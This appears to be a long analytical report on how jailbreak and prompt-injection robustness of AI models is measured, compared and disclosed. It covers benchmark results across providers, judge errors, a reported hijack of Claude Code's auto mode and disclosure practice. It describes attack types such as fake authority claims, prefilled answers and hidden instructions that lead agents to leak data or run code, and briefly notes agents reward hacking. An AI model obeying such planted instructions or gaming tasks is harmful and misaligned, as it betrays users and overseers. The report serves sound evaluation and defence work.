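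The judge's errors probably make all the counts too low. When people checked 600 replies by hand, they found that the automated judge had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If those rates held throughout, an attack that really worked on 90% of the goals would get a measured rate of:

0.764 × 0.90 + 0.023 × 0.10 = 0.69

This is below the 75% cut-off, so the attack wouldn't count as universal. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed jailbreaks, but argue that the judge's errors were similar enough across models for the comparison to be valid. The difference between 385 and zero makes their argument hard to dispute.

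FAR.AI has a stake in the results because it promotes a minimum standard for safeguards based on this test. But it doesn't sell a product that would fix the failures, and it found no failures in two of the four models. Their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks in the same test. xAI's progress was less even. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal combinations as Grok 4.3 in every other area.

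Gray Swan, the AI security company that runs the red-teaming competitions, publishes test results for more recent models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* but keeps the test items private. In November 2026, a single attack had a 1.4% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% from GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% from Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%.

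GPT-6.2 Sol's 2.3% in Gray Swan's test and GPT-5.6 Sol's zero in FAR.AI's test do not show that OpenAI's safeguards got worse, because the two tests count successful attacks differently. An attack that works on 2% of goals adds to Gray Swan's rate but would not have got past FAR.AI's first round.

Some press coverage of the tracker is about reward hacking, in which an agent takes a forbidden shortcut on an ordinary task. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reported that Gemini 3.8 Flash "gamed the system" in 62.8% of tests and GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%. Nobody attacks the agent in these tests, so the results aren't evidence about its resilience.

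### Prompt injection

The system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against that model and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks come from a benchmark that Anthropic built with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and other developers. In its 28 scenarios, the attacker tries to make an agent do something irreversible, such as deleting data or sending money. The organisers kept 1,130 of the attacks that people had submitted, choosing those that transferred well between models.

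Among the other providers' models, Meta's Muse Spark did best, at 16.5%. GPT-5.5 scored 20.8%, and the two other versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, scored 30.4% and 43.9%. Anthropic also reported a result for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but warned that it wasn't comparable because people had developed some of the attacks on that model.

A provider that publishes a test its own model wins deserves some suspicion. In one respect, however, Anthropic put its own models at a disadvantage by running them without added safeguards, while the other models ran on their public services, which may have had some. Because the benchmark's attacks are fixed, Anthropic also ran tests with attackers who refine their methods against models. Here are the results for four Claude models with reasoning on and no added safeguards.

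| Model | Benchmark: success within 15 attempts | Coding scenarios broken | Browser scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 13 of 40 | 11 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 8 of 40 | 71 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 23 of 40 | 81 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 7 of 40 | 9 of 129 |

Claude Sonnet 5 was the weakest of the four models on the benchmark but the strongest in both of the other tests. Claude Mythos 5 came second on the benchmark, but the attacker succeeded in more than half of its browser scenarios. The attacker had 200 attempts at each coding scenario and ten at each browser scenario, so the two columns can't be compared. The models can be compared within each column because they faced the same test, and their order changed from one test to another.

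The browser results also depended heavily on the safeguards around the model. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which check both incoming material and the agent's outgoing actions, the attacker succeeded in one scenario against Claude Opus 4.8 and in none against the other three models. Anthropic's Cowork product always runs with some safeguards, so the figures in the table describe the models rather than what a customer would experience.

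OpenAI tests its models against its own attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, direct attacks from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, succeeded about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Instructions hidden in material that an agent reads succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Anthropic's comparison found the reverse order, with attackers more than twice as likely to succeed against Luna as against Sol. OpenAI's three figures are close enough that their order may be due to chance. Even so, a deployer who read only OpenAI's results would see no reason to avoid Luna, although Anthropic's results give a good one.

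OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, October 2026). The 2.87% success rate for indirect attacks would be a modest improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.77%, provided that OpenAI hadn't changed the test in between.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* compares several of the newest models. PromptArmor sells AI security, and it advertises the benchmark's high attack success rates as an advantage over other benchmarks. Its researchers planted attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and based them on attacks the company had found in real products. The attackers' goals included stealing data and installing ransomware. These are 11 of the 22 results.

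| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 51.4% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

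The intervals for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 overlap, so the test doesn't clearly separate them, but it does separate Gemini 4 Carbon from Claude Fable 5.2. All the percentages fit whole numbers of successes out of 210, which would mean five for Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor labels the results "k=5", so the 210 might be 42 cases run five times each. If so, the intervals are probably too narrow, as in Cisco's test.

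PromptArmor has an interest in frightening results, but that would affect all the models alike, and PromptArmor has no obvious reason to favour Google over xAI. The gap between 2.4% and 91.4% is therefore more credible as a comparison between models than either figure is as a forecast of what would happen in a real company.

Another vendor, Alice, which sells AI safety services, also simulated office work but found that leading models fell for planted instructions much more often. In August, its *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026) tested eight leading models as office agents in 147 scenarios from seven industries, and every model failed in most of them.

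### Open-weight models

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every plain request for help with weapons of mass destruction, hacking and terrorism. Three kinds of jailbreak succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area. In MLCommons' terms, that is a Resilience Gap of nearly 100 percentage points.

None of the three jailbreaks needed much skill. One relied on a false claim of authority and took about 45 minutes to develop. Another, which took 150 minutes, supplied the beginning of the model's answer. The third took 15 minutes because someone had already written it for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared it on social media. It worked on the new model unchanged. A provider that runs its collection of old jailbreaks before each release would have caught it.

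The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. The researchers, like Timm, work for FAR.AI. Their test didn't compare DeepSeek with other models, so it doesn't show how much worse DeepSeek was than its rivals.

US government tests of another Chinese open-weight model had more mixed results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on the model when it acted as an office agent. CAISI then used an automated attacker, which needed more attempts to break GLM-5.2 than to break other open-weight models, but fewer than to break closed US models. This test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, and CAISI says that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

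GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests about hacking, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI had it develop exploits in ten longer tasks with no stated malicious purpose. Jailbreak tests don't measure this gap in refusals, which lets an attacker get the work done without a jailbreak.

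In a joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also didn't stop it from attempting exploit development or attacks on a simulated company network. Much of the assessment concerns offensive ability. For example, in one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of the network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

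CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, compares Chinese models with American ones in its report on GLM-5.2. The set-up was uneven because CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers, without any filters their developers might use, but tested the US models' safeguards as deployed to the public. CAISI discloses this and warns that tests of the Chinese companies' own services could give different results. The finding that GLM-5.2 resisted all the public hijacking attacks is easier to trust, because both the set-up and the government's interest would have favoured the opposite result.

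Open-weight models did worse than closed ones in some tests but not others. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, summed up Gray Swan's tracker as showing that open models fared worst. In Gray Swan's public competition in November 2026, which covered 24 models, attacks succeeded most often against a model from NVIDIA's open Nemotron family (11.4% of attempts) and least often against OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3%). In PromptArmor's test, however, the open Kimi K3 did about as well as the closed GPT-5.6 Sol, and the worst model was Grok 4.5, which is also closed.

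One can also reasonably object to testing bare weights at all, because a company that downloads a model can add its own filters, permissions and monitoring, which a bare model's score doesn't measure. Anthropic's browser test suggests how effective these can be, since safeguards reduced the number of broken scenarios for Claude Mythos 5 from 71 to zero. A deployer with good safeguards could perhaps build a safe mail assistant on a model that does badly in these tests.

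This defence is weaker for misuse, since someone who wants to misuse a model can download the weights and run it without the safeguards. It also doesn't apply to FAR.AI's result for DeepSeek, because Struppek and colleagues attacked the model through DeepSeek's official service, where DeepSeek could have added filters, as other providers do.

Some users regard fewer refusals as an advantage. Fireworks' *DeepSeek V4 Pro is Redefining Security Agent Economics* reports that a later version of the model didn't refuse any of 840 security tasks involving real vulnerabilities, and that each success cost half as much as with the highest-scoring model in the comparison. Fireworks hosts open models for a fee, so it has a commercial reason to publicise this. Still, a company looking for holes in its own software loses time and money whenever a model refuses to help. The test included no attackers trying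 to misuse the model, so it measured how fewer refusals benefit honest users but not how much harm they might allow.

### Are models getting harder to break?

The UK AI Security Institute has measured resilience by timing how long its own experts take to break a model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about two years of attacks on leading models, compares two models released six months apart. The team needed about 10 minutes to break the earlier one and more than seven hours to break the later one, roughly 40 times as long.

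The comparison has weaknesses, some of which Davies pointed out. It covers only two models, and the time depends on who is attacking and what they already know. The team broke the earlier model in ten minutes using a public jailbreak it already knew, while the seven hours for the later model included finding a new one. The increase is still good news, because the provider had evidently stopped the easy attacks from working. But the institute had broken every model it had tried, and Davies expected attackers to keep improving too.

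Most of the progress was also in the areas where providers had worked hardest. On one model, the team took about five hours to get help with biological misuse and about 10 minutes to get other harmful content. The latest models from different providers took between 30 minutes and five hours to break, and open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

Davies found only a weak positive link between models' robustness in an earlier Gray Swan competition and their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies attributed the gains in robustness mainly to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers that screen for harmful conversations.

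The weak link between capability and resistance may partly reflect the choice of test. When most models score near the top of a test, the small differences between them can't explain much. Newer results are mixed. In Anthropic's comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol was both the most capable and the most resistant of its family, but in Cisco's conversations, attacks succeeded twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano. Moonshot's later Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse than Kimi K3 in PromptArmor's test (50.0% versus 31.4%).

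Cisco cites a possible explanation from a study of many safety benchmarks by Ren and colleagues. They found that a model's resistance to fixed attacks is strongly correlated with its general ability, but its resistance to attackers who adapt is much less so. If that holds generally, a more capable model could score better on an old attack suite without being any better protected against attackers who adapt.

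Other comparisons between generations do show improvement. Gray Swan's tool, which refines its attacks as it goes, succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against Anthropic's coding agents with Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.56% with Claude Opus 5. In PromptArmor's test, the attack success rate fell from 91.4% for Grok 4.5 to 33.3% for Grok 4.7, and from 33.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra. These are large changes within a few months, and each pair of models faced the same test. However, the coding result may overstate the improvement, because Gray Swan's tool had been refined on earlier models before the test, and attacks can work less well on new models.

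Competitions are less useful for tracking progress. In spring 2025, participants in a competition run by Gray Swan (2025) with the UK institute made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times, a rate of 3.4%. That falls well within the range of 0.3% to 11.4% from November 2026. The models, tasks and participants were all different, so the similar rates don't show that resilience stayed the same. Returning participants also get better at these competitions.

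### Why the figures don't fit into one ranking

GPT-5.6 Sol appears in enough of these tests to show the problem.

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| FAR.AI, jailbreaks for weapons and hacking | no universal jailbreak in 1,500 combinations |
| OpenAI, direct injection | 0.05% of attacks succeeded |
| OpenAI, indirect injection | 3.77% of attacks succeeded |
| Anthropic, indirect injection | 3.1% with one attempt, 20.0% within 15 |
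| PromptArmor, indirect injection in office tasks | 33.3% |

Sol's 0.05% and Claude Opus 5's 2.0% are not directly comparable. The 0.05% is for single attempts by a user, while the 2.0% is for an attacker who gets 15 attempts to plant instructions in something the agent reads. Ranking the models by these figures would make Sol look 40 times more resistant, but it was ten times weaker in the one Anthropic test that included both.

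Adjusting for the number of attempts wouldn't fully explain the difference between the two results. On Anthropic's benchmark, the success rate against Sol within five attempts must be between 3.1% and 20.0%, so PromptArmor's 33.3% would still be higher if it also allowed five. The remaining difference must come from the tasks, the attacks or the settings. For example, PromptArmor ran every model at medium effort, while Anthropic used extended thinking.

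The choice of attacks also sets the general level of the scores, because stronger attacks give every model a worse score. Anthropic's benchmark uses attacks that had already worked on several models, and Cisco chose prompts that often succeed. FAR.AI's random combinations included many that experts would not have tried. A model's average over all three would mostly reflect how the testers had assembled their attacks.

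Results are harder to compare because each provider chooses its own tests. VentureBeat tried to put four companies' prompt-injection results in a grid and found that they had used different benchmarks and different kinds of document. Anthropic reported three tests for Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI reported an internal test for GPT-5.5, and Meta had no system card for a closed model.

The order of two models that appear together in several tests does carry over to some extent. Claude Opus 5 did better than GPT-5.6 Sol both on Anthropic's benchmark and in PromptArmor's test, which have different authors, tasks and attacks. The size of its lead is much less certain, since attacks succeeded against Sol ten times as often in one test and 3.3 times as often in the other. These results are fair evidence that Claude Opus 5 is the better choice for the mail assistant in resisting attacks, but they don't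 justify telling a customer that it is ten times safer.

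## How to report a result so that others can use it

Readers find attack results in providers' system cards, on independent leaderboards and in the press. A system card has room for detail, but the provider publishing it also wants to sell the model. Leaderboards use the same test for every model but often reduce the outcome to one number. News stories reach the most people but tend to leave out details that would help readers interpret that number.

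### System cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains where its jailbreaks came from. Attacker models, including GPT-Red, wrote a fixed set of prompts meant to jailbreak OpenAI's earlier models. Half came from an attacker that wasn't used to produce training data, so the test covers more than the attacks Astra was trained on. OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for these results. In a separate test, attackers adapt over a conversation, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. OpenAI ran both tests without its production filters.

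In the conversation test, a reply counts against the model if it could meaningfully help with a harmful request. OpenAI doesn't give the judge's error rate in the card's robustness section, so readers can't correct for it. OpenAI also expects its older models to do badly on prompts written to beat them, so some of Astra's improvement on the fixed set comes from the choice of prompts.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives more detail on attempts and safeguards. It reports results with and without added safeguards and, for its main benchmark of human-written attacks, results for one attempt and for 15. It also gives the number of scenarios in which attacks succeeded, so readers can calculate a confidence interval. An attack on the main benchmark counts as successful when the model takes an irreversible action, which takes less interpretation to judge than a jailbreak does.

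Anthropic was already dividing its results this way in February. According to VentureBeat, the card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that a single attack on an agent operating a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. Any one of these figures would have been misleading on its own.

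The figures in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, also from February, are harder to use. Google says they come from automated evaluations, not human red-teaming, and reports them as rises or falls in performance. A three-point fall could take a failure rate from 4% to 1% or from 43% to 40%, and a deployer would treat those very differently. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a fuller format, with sections on jailbreak evaluation, robustness in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological harm, and independent external testing.

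Even detailed cards are hard to compare. In Anthropic's card, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, compared with 27.0% in OpenAI's card. Both companies worked with Gray Swan, but Anthropic's benchmark had 1,130 attacks and OpenAI's had 1,810. The settings may have differed too, and OpenAI notes that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models.

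The size of an improvement also depends on the measure. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the success rate of indirect injection in OpenAI's internal test fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18. On Gray Swan's benchmark it fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a factor of about 3. The internal figure is an average over single queries, while Gray Swan's is the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts.

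Providers also choose which results go in the summary. In the summary of its June card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported the best result yet on Gray Swan's external benchmark for prompt injection. In the later card for Opus 5, an adaptive attacker succeeded in more than half of the browser scenarios when Mythos 5 had no added safeguards. Both results can be correct, but someone who read only the June summary would probably have expected the browser agent to do much better.

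### Leaderboards and public records

With an independent leaderboard, the provider doesn't choose the test. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports costs, and Davies gave times. Both are easier to grasp than a percentage, but they depend on the tester's skill and search method, so a cost from one team and a time from another can't go in the same ranking.

For open-weight models, a short public record can be enough for someone to repeat a test. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, has an entry on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b that lists the hosting company, the scanner (Garak), the type of attack and the automatic detector that judged the replies. The model passed 253 of 256 trials. From those counts, a reader can calculate a failure rate of 1.2%, with an interval from about 0.4% to 3.4% if the trials were independent. The entry covers only one kind of prompt injection, so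 its score of 98.8 does not measure the model's security in general.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands on a programmer's computer. In auto mode, a classifier, rather than the user, checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) announced that new sessions on several subscription plans would use this mode from 14 August.

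Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to run 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios ten times each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or a leak of sensitive data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran in OpenAI's agent Codex with a similar automatic review.

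Anthropic's account includes much of what a reader needs. It gives the software versions and the date (17 July), and discloses that Anthropic had not seen the scenarios and that Sol ran at a higher reasoning level than the Claude models. It also discloses that Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and that nobody had adapted them to the models tested. The testers used their own browser connection, without the protections in the companies' browser extensions, so Anthropic describes the results as a measurement of the underlying model.

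The 0.00% is weak evidence that auto mode itself stops attacks. With permission checks bypassed and no added safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, auto mode reduced two successes in 2,160 attempts to zero. The models already resisted nearly every attack, which left the classifier almost nothing to catch. Codex's review mode had more attacks to stop, because Sol failed 19.03% of the time without it.

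Other tests in the same announcement measured the classifier more directly. It blocked 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands, while paid human testers who saw the same commands caught 13.6%. On synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier missed 7% even after Anthropic had improved it. Anthropic warns that real traffic is less malicious than these attacks. The comparison with human testers was more relevant than the 0.00% because Anthropic was deciding whether to replace approval by users.

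But the 0.00% got a lot of attention. Boris Cherny of Anthropic posted that layered defences could bring the success rate of unseen indirect injection attacks to approximately zero. The software developer Simon Willison quoted another post, which suggested that Anthropic should have titled its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta", Willison's own term for the dangerous combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. He wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem.

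In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (26 August 2026), the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that got Opus 5 in auto mode to run his code when the user had only asked for a summary of a web page. He put the success rate at 60% to 80% and said that the sample was small. Blake Crosley gives the counts in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. The main version of the attack succeeded in three of five runs, and another version succeeded in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in a second.

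The 80% figure comes from four successes in five runs, with a 95% interval from about 38% to 96%. The success rate across all 15 runs is 67%, with an interval from about 42% to 85%. These runs show that a skilled person who studied the target could build an attack that works about half the time or more. They don't show how often auto mode fails against attacks in general, or how long a less skilled attacker would need. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* quotes Rehberger describing the results as "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive".

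The two results are compatible because Trajectory Labs measured how often a varied set of attacks succeeded without being written for the target, while Rehberger measured how reliably a single attack succeeded after he had written it for the target. If the testers had included his attack as a 73rd scenario and it had worked in seven of its ten runs, the overall rate would have risen from zero to 7 ÷ 730, or about 1%. Most readers would still have found that reassuring, yet anyone who copied the attack could have used it repeatedly. An average over scenarios is therefore a poor way to report whether a reliable attack exists. In addition, by the rule of three, zero successes in 72 scenarios does not rule out a success rate of about 4% for scenarios of the same kind.

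Rehberger reported the attack to Anthropic, which closed the report as "Informative", according to Crosley. In Rehberger's paraphrase, which The Next Web quotes, the company called auto mode a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier and "not a security guarantee". Anthropic had also written in its announcement that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and had recommended that users review high-stakes changes themselves. But a user who saw only the chart with 0.00% would have had little reason to expect that answer.

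Later reports also separated the larger number from its context. The day after Rehberger's post, Willison (2026) described an attack that Rehberger "claims works 80% of the time". The Next Web opened with "up to 80% of his attempts" and said further down that each version was run five times. "Up to" is accurate, but someone who stops after the first paragraph won't know that the best result came from five runs.

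### What to include

A usable report should state the following.

- The exact model, the software around it and the dates of the test. Any of these can change within weeks. OpenAI had released a new version of Codex's review mode before Anthropic published the comparison, and Anthropic says that this could change the result.
- Which safeguards were on. In UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a test of offensive ability, the institute says in one sentence that it disabled the cyber safeguards and that the results therefore don't reflect public deployment. That sentence is worth copying.
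- Who wrote the attacks, for which model, and whether they adapted them to the target. Without this, readers can't tell a result like Trajectory Labs' from one like Rehberger's.
- The number of attempts per goal, and the counts behind each percentage. Digital Applied (2026) quotes a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding, with 200 attempts per scenario. In the later Opus 5 card, an attacker with 200 attempts per scenario broke 8 of 40 coding scenarios, or 20%, against Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model. If the two tests were the same, both percentages describe one result, counted by attempt and by scenario.
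- What counted as a success, who or what judged it, and how often the judge was wrong, since judge errors alone can reverse a ranking.
- A confidence interval that reflects the number of different scenarios. Ten runs of one scenario reveal little about the next one.
- Results on harmless requests under the same settings. Otherwise a model can earn a good score by refusing everything.
- The result of an older or rival model on the same test. The percentage depends on how strong the attacks were, and a comparison gives readers some idea of that.
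- Who paid for the test, who decided what to publish, and whether the provider saw the results first.
- What the tester has withheld, why, and who can get access to it.
- Any corrections since publication, because people will go on quoting the old number. OpenAI keeps a dated change log at the top of the GPT-6 Astra card, where it recorded in September that a misconfigured test had produced wrong values for some health evaluations.

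The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, follows several of these practices. It gives the dates on which SecureBio received access, delivered findings and got updated versions of the model. It also separates the variants by their safeguards. An early variant without the system's biological classifiers rarely refused requests to evade biological screening, while every variant with full production safeguards refused them throughout. If the report had named only "GPT-6.2 Astra", readers could have assumed that either result applied to every variant.

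### Rewriting a headline

Suppose a newspaper reports that "Model X fails 40% of security tests". The tests could be jailbreaks, planted instructions or even hacking exercises. Here is what a complete statement might look like, with invented details:

> From 2 to 6 November 2026, Tester Y attacked Model X (version of 15 October) in a mail assistant that could read and send mail. Y hid instructions in incoming mail in 100 different scenarios, using attacks that its staff had written for two older models and did not adapt to Model X. With the provider's filters off and ten attempts per scenario, the assistant forwarded private mail to the attacker at least once in 40 scenarios (40%, 95% confidence interval 31% to 50%). It did so in 90 of the 1,000 attempts (9%). With the filters on, it did so in 12 scenarios (12%, interval 7% to 20%), and it completed 94 of 100 ordinary mail tasks. A program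 checked the sent mail, and Y's staff found no errors in its results for a sample of 200 attempts. The previous model failed in 63 of the same 100 scenarios with filters off. The provider paid for the test and saw the results a week early, but Y decided what to publish. Y has made no corrections. It keeps the attacks private because they still work, and will show them to other testers on request.

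One test produced 40%, 9% and 12%, so whoever picks the number largely decides how safe the model sounds. A journalist can't print the whole statement, but "Hidden instructions hijacked Model X in 40 of 100 tests with its filters off" would fit in a headline. The provider can put a sentence like this at the top of its report so that nobody has to write one in a hurry.

### What to withhold

The main reason to publish attacks is to let others confirm that they work, check whether the judge was right, and try them on models that the tester didn't cover. Outsiders couldn't do this in a dispute over Claude Fable 5. A researcher claimed to have jailbroken the model. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Readers without access to the prompts and outputs can't check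 either side's claim.

Publishing also has drawbacks. Anyone can use a working attack until the provider blocks it, and nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Published prompts may also end up in training data, which would leave them of little use as a test.

How much to hold back depends on what the attack can do. A jailbreak that gets step-by-step help with a chemical weapon could do great harm before anyone fixes it, and few people need to see its exact wording to believe that it exists. The case for publishing is stronger for a prompt injection against a widely used coding agent, because users can protect themselves by isolating the agent. It is stronger still if the provider says that the product is working as designed, because researchers normally withhold details only until a repair is made, and the provider may never make one.

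Testers have found several compromises between publishing their attacks in full and withholding them. MLCommons restricts access to its attack prompts, and the organisers of the Gray Swan competition published only attacks that the closed models had resisted. Rehberger explained his method publicly but concealed part of the test site's address and restricted who could load its contents, partly so that he could reuse the site. A tester can also publish the attack families and their success rates first, and the prompts once the provider has blocked them.

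### Reporting a flaw to the provider

A researcher who finds a serious jailbreak first has to report it to someone who can fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (AI Frontiers magazine, August 2026) that this often isn't possible. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI.

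Their first complaint is that, among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes or have no such programme. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply.

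Even where reporting channels exist, secrecy can keep others from using the results. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes that pay for reports of jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must be accepted into these programmes and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms cover even flaws that it has already fixed, unless it consents to disclosure. It is also unclear whether participants may warn another provider whose model has the same flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that secrecy is justified until a flaw is fixed, but they see no public benefit in making it permanent.

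Critics object that providers grade reports of flaws in their own models, often by unpublished criteria, even though a provider that wants to advertise its model's resistance to attack has a reason to understate a finding's severity. Fear of lawsuits may add to this incentive, because a written record of a known flaw could later help someone prove negligence.

Google's reason for its position is that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across disciplines and a disclosure programme is the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Google may be right that a jailbreak is harder to fix permanently than an ordinary software bug, since small variations of it can still work after a fix. But slow repairs don't justify giving researchers no better way to report a jailbreak than the thumbs-down button in Google's product,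 which has no space to describe a method and sends no acknowledgement.

The word "broken" fits some kinds of flaw better than others. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 meets several of the article's demands. Anyone can submit a report without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected providers, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, although the programme pays nothing. The word seems to fit prompt injection only partly. Rehberger's report on auto mode reached Anthropic and got an answer, but Anthropic alone decided that it described expected behaviour. Some of the article's evidence is personal experience, and Gleave leads an organisation whose work would become easier under the rules he proposes. However, anyone can check the lack of public channels on the companies' websites.

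Barton-Cooper and Gleave want providers to publish their grading criteria, accept reports all year round and limit non-disclosure agreements to the full prompts and harmful outputs. Researchers could then describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. In the longer run, they want an independent clearing house to receive reports, grade them, warn every affected provider at once and publish statistics on how long fixes take. CERT/CC, a coordination centre, has done something similar for ordinary software since 1988, passing vulnerability reports to the companies affected. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that feeds reports about AI into CERT/CC's process, but it depends on providers choosing to take part.

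### Testers with something to sell

Cisco, PromptArmor and Alice sell protection against the attacks they measure, so they benefit from high attack success rates. This interest is less likely to affect how they rank the models, unless the vendor also has a commercial tie to one of the model providers. A buyer should check for such ties before relying on a vendor's ranking.

Tests that a provider commissions tend to err in its favor. Anthropic paid for the auto mode test and published the result in an announcement that promoted the feature. The testers kept the scenarios from Anthropic, which protects against training on the test but not against selective publication, since a provider can commission several tests and announce only the most flattering one. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did so here. A provider can address this suspicion by announcing a test before it starts, or by giving the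 tester the right to publish whatever the outcome.

Non-profits have ties as well. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, FAR.AI tests models before release for many of the leading developers, and it also ranks developers' safeguards in public. This access makes its testers better informed, but an organisation that relies on it may hesitate to offend the companies that grant it. FAR.AI's harsh results for xAI and Google suggest that it hasn't hesitated much so far. Rejecting results from every tester with an interest would leave very few, so it is more practical to give extra weight to findings that go against the tester's interest. By that standard, Anthropic's finding that its own auto mode classifier missed 7% of attacks deserves more trust than the 0.00% figure in the same announcement.

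## How a provider can tell what a low score means

Suppose an outside tester tests a provider's new coding assistant against 1,000 attack goals, from insulting a colleague to breaking into a company's network. The tester reports that 400 attacks succeeded, which gives a resilience score of 0.60. Before deciding what to do, the provider has to find out how many of these successes are real, whether they affect customers, what caused them and how serious they are.

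It makes sense to do the easiest checks first, because the later ones are wasted if the low score turns out to be a mistake. The exception is a reply that looks seriously dangerous, which someone should investigate the same day.

### Is the result real?

The provider first reruns the same prompts on the same version with the same settings. Chance alone would rarely move a rate of 40% on 1,000 goals by more than about four percentage points between two runs. If the provider gets 25%, the two set-ups probably differ, perhaps because someone has updated a filter since the test. The tester should be able to help, since MLCommons expects benchmark developers to be able to reproduce the test and explain how models fail it. If the prompts are secret, the tester can rerun them.

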